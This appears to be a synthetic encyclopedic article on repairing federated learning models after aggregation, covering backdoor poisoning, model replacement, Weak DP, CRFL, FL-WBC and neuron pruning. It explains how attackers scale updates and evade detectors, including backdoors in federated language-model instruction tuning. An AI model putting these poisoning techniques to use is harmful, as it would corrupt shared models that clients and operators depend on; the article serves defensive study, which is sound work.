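# Repairing the global model after aggregation in federated learning

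## Federated training, corrupt updates and the place of repair

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread across many devices or organisations. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server merges the changes and sends the new model to the clients. A phone maker can improve a keyboard's word suggestions this way without collecting what anyone typed, and hospitals can train a shared image classifier without pooling their scans.

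The same arrangement makes cheating easy, because the server has no access to the clients' data and so cannot check how a client produced its changes. A malicious client can send changes that introduce an error into the shared model. Post-aggregation repair alters the shared model after the server has merged the changes, to try to remove what the model learned from the corrupt ones while keeping what it learned from honest clients.

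### One round of training

Most later work starts from a procedure that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. The server holds the global model, a long list of numbers (the weights) that determine how the network responds to an input. At the start of round $t$ it picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ then runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and ends up with slightly different weights. The difference between those weights and $w_t$ is the client update, $\Delta_k$. In the aggregation step the server adds a weighted average of the updates to the old model:

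$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that the chosen clients hold between them, so a client with more data counts for more. Suppose one client has 100 examples and wants to raise a certain weight by 0.4, while another has 300 and wants to lower it by 0.2. The weight moves by 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2, which is −0.05. The result goes out to a fresh selection of clients and the next round begins. In a realistic phone deployment there might be ten million clients or more, of whom the server picks 100 to 1,000 per round, according to Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*

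Averaging the weights of neural networks generally doesn't give a sensible network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, and the result performed badly. When both networks started from the same weights and trained on different data, their average did better on the full training set than either one alone. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client in a round from the same $w_t$.

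Weighting by $n_k$ is a small security hole, because the server has to trust each client's report of how much data it has. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore give every client in a round the same weight in *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defences. They also point out that researchers use the name FedAvg for different versions in published experiments, which is one of several reasons why numbers from different papers are hard to compare.

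Clients' data usually differ in distribution. One person's messages are not a random sample of everyone's, and the best model for that person may be a poor model for the population. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Non-IID data matter for security because they make honest clients' updates differ, sometimes a lot, so a corrupt update can be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

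### Poisoning, backdoors and two measures

Poisoning means sending corrupt updates. An attacker can do it by training normally on doctored data (data poisoning) or by editing the update before sending it (model poisoning), and many attacks combine the two. Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. Sun and colleagues note that it is easier to detect than targeted poisoning because the model gets visibly worse at its main task.

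Targeted poisoning aims to cause chosen errors without affecting the model's other outputs. Its best-studied form is the backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, and then gives the attacker's answer. The trigger may be an artificial pattern, such as a white square in the corner of an image, or a natural feature. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to complete particular sentences with a word of the attacker's choice. With a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't need to alter the input when the model is in use, because an ordinary image of a green car already contains the trigger.

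Two numbers describe how such an attack, or a defence against it, has gone. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's answer. If $\tilde D$ is a set of triggered inputs, $\tau$ the attacker's answer and $f$ the model, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\left|\{x \in \tilde D : f(x) = \tau\}\right|}{|\tilde D|}$$

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. A good repair lowers the attack success rate without changing clean accuracy.

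The attack success rate can be above zero even when an attack fails. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a failed attack scored 10% because a tenth of the test images really were birds. High clean accuracy isn't evidence of a model without a backdoor, since the attacker wants it high too. Only someone who has the trigger can compute the attack success rate. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves have the trigger, but the operator of a real server usually doesn't.

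### How one update can take over an average

Averaging mostly dilutes a single unmodified bad update among many honest ones. But FedAvg does not check for outliers or account for an update's size, as *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) points out, so an attacker can overcome this by sending a larger update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this attack model replacement.

Take ten clients with equal weight and look at a single weight of the global model, currently 0.50. The attacker has trained a backdoored model in which this weight is 0.80. Suppose the nine honest updates roughly cancel. If the attacker sends the plain difference, 0.30, the average moves by 0.03 and the global weight becomes 0.53. If the attacker multiplies the difference by ten and sends 3.0, the average moves by 0.30 and the global weight lands on 0.80. Doing this for every weight at once replaces the global model with the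 attacker's. In symbols, if $m$ clients count equally and the attacker wants the model $X$, the update to send is

$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = m\,(X - w_t)$$

and the new global model is $X$ plus one $m$-th of the sum of the honest updates. If those updates sum to 0.09 in the example, the weight ends at 0.809 instead of 0.80, which is close enough. Where the server also scales the average by a learning rate of its own, the multiplier changes to compensate; in both of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main experiments it was 100.

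The attack's weak point is its assumption that the honest updates cancel out. They tend to do so as training converges, so the attack works best late in training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that the updates did not cancel out during their training runs, and instead used a tunable multiplier between 1 and the number of clients.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, one malicious client chosen in a single round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. An attacker who poisoned only the training data, without scaling the update, failed completely in the same single-round setting. When attackers participated repeatedly in the image task, one who controlled 1% of the clients and used model replacement did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%.

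In the rounds after the attack, honest clients' updates overwrote the backdoor only slowly, and even a weak word-prediction backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. On the image task, the attack success rate fell soon after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to honest training first moving the model away from the attacker's solution, then letting it converge to a nearby solution that also contained the backdoor. Waiting for honest training to remove a backdoor is therefore a poor repair, and a single low attack success rate is weak evidence that the backdoor has gone.

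### Before, during or after aggregation

Defences that act before aggregation inspect the client updates and discard suspicious ones, such as an update of 3.0 among updates of 0.01. Defences that act during aggregation accept all the updates but merge them by a rule that limits the influence of each one, for instance by taking the median of the proposed values instead of the mean. Defences that act after aggregation try to repair the merged model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a survey, classifies defences by these three stages and describes how, in the last, the server "reviews and amends the global model", keeping the valuable information and removing the corrupt.

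A server may need to repair the global model after aggregation because attackers can make bad updates hard to tell from good ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained backdoored models with an extra penalty for looking unusual to the server's detector, and the resulting updates passed as honest. A server that tightens its filter in response will start to reject honest clients with unusual data, who are the reason for using federated training.

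*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested two filters, Krum and FreqFed, against poisoned data in language model fine-tuning. Both kept the attack success rate near zero as long as most clients were clean. They failed when a small amount of poisoned data was spread over very many clients, because no single update stood out.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalise this into a claim about which defence suits which attack. A corrupt update is easier to filter out or cap the further it lies from the honest ones. One that lies closer changes the model less, so its effect is easier to remove afterwards without damaging the rest of the model. On this view, repair deals with the corrupt updates that filters let through, and an attacker who knows that only one kind of defence is in place can choose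 an attack that it misses.

*FedGraph* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning large language models, gives repair less weight. Its review of earlier defences says that preventing a backdoor during federated training generally works better than purifying the model later, but adds that the preventive methods are much less effective on models of this size.

Papers disagree about which of the three stages some defences belong to, mostly those that clip (scale something down when its size exceeds a limit) and add random noise. Sun and colleagues proposed one that became known as Weak DP, after differential privacy, the privacy technique it borrows from. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed another, CRFL. Nguyen and colleagues put both under "during", while Dao and colleagues put both under "after". *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also puts Weak DP under "after". *Data and Model Poisoning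 Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) puts clipping with noise under "before". Papers also disagree about feedback tests. Nguyen and colleagues count a test in which clients try out the new global model and report back as "during", while Wan and colleagues count a similar test as "after".

Weak DP has several labels because it does two things at different times. It clips each client update, which must happen before aggregation, and then adds noise, which Wan and colleagues describe as going into the global model. CRFL is easier to classify because the server aggregates first, then clips the merged model and adds noise to it. If repair means any change to the global model after aggregation that aims to remove the effect of corrupt updates, then CRFL and the noise in Weak DP count as repair, but the clipping in Weak DP does not.

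### What the average hides

Repair has a difficulty that filtering doesn't, because someone who has only the merged model cannot tell which client updates produced it. Suppose three clients send updates of 1, 1 and 4 for some weight. The average is 2, and the global model is the same as if all three had sent 2. The 4 may be an attack, in which case the right correction would be to bring the change back to 1, but if all three clients sent 2, there may be nothing to correct.

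More weights don't help either, since each has the same ambiguity. For any guess at what the attacker contributed, some set of honest updates would produce the observed sum. Even the separate updates would not be enough to identify the attacker, because the client who sent 4 may be honest and have unusual data.

So repair needs information from somewhere other than the average. Five sources are in use:

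- **Weight size.** A backdoor often needs unusually large weights to overturn a correct answer, so the server can shrink the model's weights or blur them with noise.
- **Neuron activity on clean inputs.** Neurons that stay quiet on ordinary data but remain in the network may be there to recognise the trigger, and the server can delete them.
- **Clean reference data.** With a small set of trusted examples the server can train the merged model a little further, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor.
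- **A reconstructed trigger.** The server can search for a small change to the input that sends many different inputs to the same answer, and then train the model to ignore that change.
- **Stored records of who sent what.** If the server kept the old updates and knows which clients were malicious, it can subtract their contributions or rebuild the model without them.

All of these except the stored records are indirect evidence. A backdoor tends to produce large weights, quiet neurons and short cuts to one answer, but honest training on unusual data can produce them as well. For example, Wu and colleagues found that deleting quiet neurons removed a backdoor that turned nines into ones, but the same procedure failed when the backdoor turned nines into fives. They attribute the failure to normal and backdoored behaviour sometimes using the same neurons.

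### What secure aggregation takes away

Many federated systems hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. A keyboard model, for example, commonly has at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary, and that weight changes only if the user typed the word. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

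The core of it is simple. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Take the updates 1, 1 and 4 again, from clients A, B and C. A and B agree on 5, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C agree on 3, which C adds and A subtracts. B and C agree on 7, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 from A, 1 − 5 + 7 = 3 from B and 4 + 3 − 7 = 0 from C. The sum is 6, as it should be, and the odd one out has vanished. (The real protocol works with remainders modulo a large number, so that each masked value looks completely random, and it has further steps for phones that drop out halfway.)

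A filter that compares client updates has no individual updates to compare here. Repair is less affected, because it draws most of its information from the merged model. The server can measure the size of that model's weights. It can also use clean reference data or trigger reconstruction with only the merged model and suitable inputs to run through it.

Neuron activity also remains available under secure aggregation, depending on who measures it. In Wu and colleagues' method, the clients measure it on their own data, and each sends the server a ranking of the neurons or a keep-or-delete vote on each one. The server needs only the average ranking or the vote totals, so it could in principle collect these through secure aggregation. But malicious clients would also contribute rankings or votes, and nobody could see what each one submitted.

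Under secure aggregation, the server may know which clients took part in a round, but it never sees their individual updates, so it cannot store them or subtract them later. Wan and colleagues mark both of the stored-update repairs they review as incompatible with secure aggregation. They also state more broadly that defences after aggregation necessarily need historical information from the clients, which is true of those two methods but wrong for the other four sources. Even without secure aggregation, the records may not exist. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to keep updates once the server had applied them, and recommended on privacy grounds that they be short-lived.

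Dao and colleagues argue that a server with its own clean reference data contradicts the privacy guarantee that motivates federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues answer that the data could come from public sources, a few users who opt in or one trusted client, and they keep their own reference set (2,000 images) smaller than the average client's share. Their answer is reasonable where such data exist and resemble what the clients hold, but these conditions are hard to meet for private messages or rare diseases.

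### Every round, or once at the end

Repairs also differ in when they run. CRFL clips the merged model and adds noise in every round except the last, when it only clips. Wu and colleagues delete neurons once, after training. Papers often don't distinguish between these two timings. For example, Nguyen and colleagues say in one place that post-aggregation defences run after all training is finished, and in another that they run after local models are merged.

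A repair in every round can be gentle, because honest clients then train on the repaired model and can recover any accuracy it lost. But malicious clients also receive the repaired model, so they can test whether their backdoor survived and adjust their next update accordingly. Hu and colleagues describe an existing attack, 3DFed, that works in a similar way. It plants an indicator alongside the backdoor, checks the indicator when the next global model arrives, and strengthens or weakens the attack based on the result.

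A single repair at the end gives the attacker no such feedback. It also has to deal with everything that has built up during training, and any accuracy lost in the repair stays lost unless someone trains the model further. Training also has no clear end in many deployed systems. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that clients go on updating a federated model for as long as it is in use, so a repaired model can later acquire a new backdoor.

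## Clipping the model and adding noise

The simplest repairs shrink the model's weights, add random noise to them, or do both, without locating the backdoor. They rely on the backdoor being more fragile than everything else the model has learned.

### Weak DP

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one participant. A common way to get it in federated learning is to cap the size of each client's update and then add enough noise to hide what is left. Sun and colleagues borrowed both steps for Weak DP but used much less noise, because they wanted to stop attacks and were not trying to protect privacy. For $m$ clients with equal weight, the new global model is

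$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/c)} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\|\Delta_k\|$ is the length, or norm, of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), $c$ is the limit on that length, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each weight. Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction.

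Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the limit and trains a backdoored model close enough to the current one that the scaled-up update just fits within it. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round, one of them always the attacker. The attacker wanted sevens written by 30 particular people to be classified as ones. A limit of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected the honest clients, since in most rounds nine out of ten of their updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 didn't stop the attack, but adding noise to the model at that limit weakened the backdoor further without much harm to the main task. The amount of noise is unclear, because the paper gives 0.025 as the variance in one place (a standard deviation of about 0.16) and as the standard deviation in another. The paper gives no rule for choosing the limit or the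 noise.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, measured the effect of each step. On a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment, clipping alone reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 43%, and adding noise after clipping reduced it to about 35%. On Reddit comments, clipping left two backdoors with success rates of roughly 62% and 60%, and noise reduced these to 57% and 55%. In these tests, the noise, which is the only part of Weak DP that counts as repair, lowered success rates by a further five to eight percentage points.

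### CRFL

Xie and colleagues clip the merged model instead of the client updates. If $w_t$ is the model that comes out of aggregation in round $t$, the server sends the clients

$$\tilde w_t = \frac{w_t}{\max(1,\ \|w_t\|/\rho_t)} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2 I)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the largest length that the server allows the whole model to have.

A model with two weights, 3 and 4, has length $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. If the limit is 2, the server multiplies both weights by 2/5 and gets 1.2 and 1.6. It then adds random noise, say +0.07 and −0.12, and sends out 1.27 and 1.48. Clipping alone wouldn't change a linear classifier's answers, because the scores of all the classes shrink by the same factor. But it makes the noise larger relative to the weights. Noise of 0.1 is 2% of this model's length before clipping and 5% after.

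Noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights also adds up to a random vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Xie and colleagues' classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has about 7,850 weights, so their usual $\sigma$ of 0.01 gives noise of length about 0.9. They limit the length of the model's weight vector to just above 2 at first and raise the limit by 0.1 per round. In a network with ten million weights, the same $\sigma$ would give noise of length about 32, so larger models can't simply use the same value.

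After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and reuses them for every input. It classifies each input with all the copies and returns the most common prediction. If that class's lead is too small to rule out chance, CRFL abstains. With 1,000 copies and the paper's error tolerance, the lead must be at least about 12 percentage points.

### What the certificate promises

The certificate in CRFL (Certifiably Robust Federated Learning) applies to one input at a time. It guarantees that the vote on that input would have had the same winner if the attackers had trained on clean data, as long as their changes to the training examples were smaller than a certain radius.

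The proof compares the poisoned model with an imaginary twin from the same training run without the attack. If the two lie close together relative to the noise, a noisy copy of one could almost as easily be a noisy copy of the other, and the two sets of votes can't differ much. A lopsided vote can tolerate a larger distance between the twins than a close one. The rest of the proof bounds the distance that an attack of a given strength can create. For $R$ attackers with identical settings, the radius works out as

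$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,a}\sqrt{\frac{V}{2C}}, \qquad a = p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,\frac{q}{b}$$

The quantity $a$ measures the strength of one attacker. It is the product of the attacker's weight in the average ($p$), the factor by which the attacker scales up the update ($\gamma$), the number of local training steps ($\tau$), the local learning rate ($\eta$) and the poisoned share of each training batch ($q/b$). $L$ bounds how fast the training gradient changes as a training example changes. $V = -\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{v_1} - \sqrt{v_2})^2\right)$ measures how decisive the vote was, where $v_1$ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's vote share and $v_2$ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. $C$ depends on the number of rounds since the attack.

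The default MNIST experiment has 20 clients, including one attacker. The attacker scales the update by 10 and poisons 5 of every 100 examples. With vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3, well above the trigger's size of 0.1. A second attacker would halve the radius. With one attacker, a scaling factor of 100, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues used in their main experiments, would reduce the radius to 0.13.

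In Xie and colleagues' experiments, raising $\sigma$ during training widened the certified radius on all three datasets but lowered accuracy. Replacing the weighted average with RFA, an aggregation rule that gives outlying updates less weight, greatly widened the radius because it makes the attacker's $p$ small. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a similar result. With 3 attackers among 20 clients, CRFL reached 71.6% accuracy and a radius of 0.15, while the paper's own method, which detected all the attackers, reached 76.8% and a radius of 4.5.

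The role of time is odd. $C$ is a product with one factor for every round after the attack:

$$C = \prod_{t > t_{\text{attack}}} \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\right)$$

Each factor is the probability that a standard normal number lies within $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ of zero. It is always below 1, so with enough clean rounds $C$ goes to zero and the radius becomes infinite. But in the MNIST experiment $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ is above 300, so the factor is effectively 1. Xie and colleagues noticed that more rounds didn't increase the largest radius and attributed this to numerical issues, but the problem seems more fundamental than rounding. At a ratio of 2, each factor would be about 0.95, and 100 clean rounds would make the radius ten times as large. But on a model with 7,850 weights, the noise would then be some 44 times as long as the model itself and would destroy whatever the model had learned.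 When Xie and colleagues actually trained the clean twin, the distance between the two models did shrink round by round after the attack, but the certified radius reflects almost none of that recovery.

The certificate also assumes that all the attackers attack in the same single round and behave honestly in every other round. Xie and colleagues sketch an extension to repeated attacks but don't test it. The proof needs a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys, which rules out ordinary neural networks. All the experiments use logistic regression, and Xie and colleagues say that computing $L$ for a neural network is an open question. The value of $L$ in the experiments accounts only for changes to the inputs, although the attackers also changed the labels.

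The most awkward limit in practice is that the server can't compute a radius without knowing $R$, $\gamma$, $q/b$ and the attack round, all of which the attacker chooses. A real operator could therefore only say that a prediction is safe against attacks up to some assumed strength.

Outside federated learning, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) goes somewhat beyond this kind of proof. It combines noise during training with noise at test time in a single certificate that covers changes to both the training data and the test input.

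### Noise against stronger attacks

Hu and colleagues tested Weak DP on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and EMNIST (handwritten digits). They used 200 clients, 20 in each round, and the mix of classes varied between clients. Besides model replacement, they used two attacks that avoid large or unusual updates. Constrain-and-scale penalises the attacker's model for moving away from the previous global model. Edge-case PGD poisons with rare inputs and keeps the attacker's model within a fixed distance of the previous global model.

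| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, Weak DP | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Weak DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, model replacement | 85.2% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | 87.4% | 79.3% | 13.9% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case PGD | 88.2% | 72.1% | 63.7% | 15.8% |
| EMNIST, model replacement | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 9.2% |
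| EMNIST, constrain-and-scale | 98.6% | 98.5% | 53.2% | 51.5% |
| EMNIST, edge-case PGD | 99.1% | 98.7% | 88.4% | 85.0% |

On EMNIST, Weak DP lowered accuracy by less than half a point. It did almost nothing against the two attacks with small updates but worked against model replacement, the attack that clipping handles best. On CIFAR-10, it cut the edge-case attack's success by three quarters but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Against constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10, the defended model had lower clean accuracy than the undefended one, and the attack succeeded more often.

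CRFL has the same tradeoff between stopping backdoors and preserving accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested it against a newer attack called F3BA and raised the noise until the certified radius exceeded the size of the trigger in every round. This stopped the attack but sharply reduced accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2018 that clipping and noise strong enough to defeat their backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

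BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, compares defenses under equal conditions but has no results for Weak DP or CRFL. The closest defenses it tests are clipping of client updates without noise, and FLAME, a filter that also clips and adds noise. The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 clients with differing data, 10 of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled 10% of all clients and poisoned the model for 300 rounds after it had converged.

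When the attackers struck in a single round with scaled-up updates, clipping cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to zero. It was much less effective when attackers took part at random over the 300 rounds. A fixed trigger pattern still succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 58% without a defence. Two newer attacks, A3FL and IBA, which keep adjusting the trigger to suit the current global model, succeeded 90% and 100% of the time. Under FLAME, A3FL and IBA succeeded almost every time, and the fixed pattern's success rate rose to 84%. Only about 4% of the updates that FLAME discarded in that test were malicious. FLAME is designed to keep its noise small, so its failure doesn't show how CRFL would perform with more noise.

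More noise may not help, though. On CIFAR-10, an optimised trigger worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything. Dao and colleagues think that such triggers imitate natural features of the target class. If they are right, the model learned part of the "backdoor" from honest clients, and a server can't remove that part without making the model worse at recognising the class.

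Noise that clients add to their own updates for privacy weakens backdoors, but it also hides poisoned updates from filters, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. Noise that the server adds after aggregation avoids this problem because any filter has already run.

### Why corruption outlasts the attack, and noise aimed at it

Weak DP and CRFL add noise evenly to all the weights. A more targeted repair would disturb only the corrupted ones. *FL-WBC*, by a different group (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021), looked for those weights by examining why an attack's effect can last for many rounds after the attackers have left.

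Let $\delta$ be the difference between the model without the attack and the poisoned one. When an honest client takes one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the difference changes roughly to

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_{\text{old}}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the client's loss, or how much the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose that $\delta$ lies along a direction with curvature 2 and that $\eta$ is 0.1. Each step multiplies the difference by 0.8, so about 1% of it is left after 20 steps. Along a direction with zero curvature, each step multiplies the difference by 1, so it never shrinks. Honest training doesn't remove it because the honest data give the same gradient with or without the corruption. In Sun, Li and colleagues' experiments, $H\delta$ was close to zero whenever an attack was effective, and more than 60% of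 the entries of $H$ were zero in most training steps, which leaves a lot of room for corruption that honest training doesn't remove.

The server has no access to $H$, so in FL-WBC the honest clients do the repair during their own training. After each step, a client makes a rough estimate of the curvature for each weight by comparing its latest weight changes with those of the previous step. It also draws a random number for each weight from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The client adds this number, multiplied by the learning rate, to the weight only if the estimated curvature is smaller than the number's absolute value. The added noise then reaches the global model through the client's ordinary update.

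Sun, Li and colleagues tested FL-WBC on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. About one round in ten was an attack round, in which five of the ten participating clients were malicious. The attack used no trigger and was meant to make the model misclassify either one or ten chosen images. The researchers argue that their method extends to backdoors, but they did not test this. With one target image and identically distributed client data, FL-WBC undid the attack within one round while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. Evenly spread noise, whether added by the server or the clients, took more than five rounds with the same loss of accuracy.

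The paper also argues that attackers can't adapt to FL-WBC, because the noise is random and depends on data they don't have. That isn't very convincing, since an attacker doesn't need to predict the noise and would only need a corruption that tolerates noise of that size. The paper doesn't test such an attack.

Every version of the repair lowered accuracy more when clients' data differed. With ten target images, undoing the attack in one round lowered accuracy by up to 3% with FL-WBC when clients had similar data and by up to 10% when they didn't. Evenly spread noise lowered it by more than 9% and more than 40%, respectively. Sun, Li and colleagues explain that a client with only a few classes of data trains only part of the network, which leaves more flat directions where corruption can persist. What other clients have legitimately learned can lie in those directions too. If one hospital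 has no scans of a certain disease, the weights that recognise the disease look flat on its data, and it will add noise to them just as it would to a backdoor.

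## Pruning neurons and limiting extreme weights

FL-WBC adds noise to individual weights that seem unused on a client's data. Pruning applies a similar test to whole neurons and deletes those whose activations stay low on clean inputs.

### Quiet neurons

A neuron in an image classifier gives a high output when the pattern it detects is present and a low or zero output otherwise. A neuron that detects only the trigger would therefore give a low or zero output on ordinary images, so deleting it should reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

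In Fine-Pruning, an earlier defence for single networks, the network's owner runs clean images through it and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A convolutional layer slides a set of small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector counts as one neuron, and its activity is the sum of its outputs over all positions.) The owner then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops before accuracy on a validation set falls too far.

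A federated server usually has no representative images for this measurement, so Wu and colleagues had the clients do it. Nguyen and colleagues' survey calls Wu's method the first post-aggregation defence against backdoors in federated learning, because the survey doesn't count Weak DP as one.

### Two ways to count the votes

Some of the clients who measure the activity are attackers, and they can lie about it. If clients sent their raw averages, one attacker could report an enormous value for the backdoor neuron and outweigh everyone else, much as a scaled-up update does in training. In the ranking vote, clients therefore send only an order. With $C$ neurons in the layer, client $i$ gives rank 1 to the most active neuron and rank $C$ to the quietest. For each neuron $k$, the server averages the ranks from all $N$ clients,

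$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_k^i$$

and deletes the neurons with the highest averages first.

In the majority vote, the server announces a pruning rate $p$. Each client marks the least active fraction $p$ of the neurons with a 0 for "delete" and the rest with a 1 for "keep". The server averages the marks and deletes the neurons with the lowest averages first.

Suppose four honest clients and one attacker rank the ten neurons in a layer. Neuron B detects the trigger, and neuron H does useful work but isn't very active.

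| Neuron | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Attacker | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 7.8 |
| H | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 8.0 |

The honest clients alone would give B an average of 9.5 and H an average of 7.5, so the server would delete B first. The attacker's ranks reverse the order, so it deletes H first. If that lowers accuracy too much, the server stops pruning and B stays in the model.

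In a majority vote with a pruning rate of 20%, each client marks its two least active neurons for deletion. A mark counts as 0 and no mark as 1, and the server deletes the neurons with the lowest averages first. All four honest clients mark B and none marks H, while the attacker marks H but not B. B then averages 0.2 and H averages 0.8, so the server still deletes B first. At a rate of 40%, every honest client marks both neurons. The attacker's vote leaves H at 0 and B at 0.2, so the server deletes H first. The majority vote therefore resists a false vote only when the pruning rate leads honest clients to mark B but not H. Wu and colleagues found that rates between 30% and 70% worked well, but say that a server may have to try several, each of which takes another round of communication.

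Neither vote distinguishes a dishonest minority of clients from an honest minority with unusual data. In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, each of the ten clients had data from three of the ten classes, so on average three clients had data from any given class. A neuron that matters for only one class might therefore get three "keep" votes out of ten.

The accuracy check is the main protection for such a neuron. The server tests the model on a small validation set as it prunes, and in these experiments it stopped when accuracy fell by more than one percentage point between two tests. The check protects the neuron only if the validation set contains the class in question. A server without a validation set can ask the clients to report accuracy at different pruning rates, but attackers can lie in these reports too.

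### Limiting extreme weights

After pruning, the clients can fine-tune the model for about ten more rounds to recover lost accuracy. The attackers also take part in the fine-tuning and strengthen whatever is left of the backdoor. Wu and colleagues therefore end with a third step that needs nothing from the clients.

The server computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights in the last convolutional layer and sets every weight outside the range $\mu \pm \Delta\sigma$ to zero. If the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 3, a weight of 0.12 stays the same and a weight of 0.40 becomes 0. The server starts with a large $\Delta$ and lowers it until accuracy starts to drop.

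The argument for this step is that a triggered image of a nine still looks mostly like a nine. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score for "nine". If only two neurons respond to the trigger, each must add more than 5 to the score for the attacker's class to change the answer, which takes large weights. If forty neurons respond, each must add only a little over 0.25, which doesn't require unusual weights.

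Pruning helps the weight limits by removing spare neurons that a backdoor could otherwise spread across, and tests of the limits without pruning fit this argument. On MNIST, in a network with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, the limits alone cut the attack success rate from over 99% to an average of 3.2%. *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, the conference version of the work by Wu, Yang and colleagues, also reports results for a network with 20 and 50 neurons. With the limits alone, the success rate there averaged 42.5% and ranged from 0.3% to 99.2%, depending on which digit the attacker wanted misclassified and as what.

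### What the three steps achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the combination on three datasets. For each dataset, ten clients held three classes apiece, and all ten took part in every round. On Fashion-MNIST, one attacker used a single-pixel trigger. On CIFAR-10, four attackers used a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger. The figures are averages over different choices of victim and target class.

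| Dataset | Measure | No repair | Pruning and weight limits | Pruning, fine-tuning and weight limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean accuracy | 98.3% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| MNIST | Attack success | 99.7% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy | 88.1% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Attack success | 99.7% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 72.4% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 87.6% | 13.0% | 32.7% |

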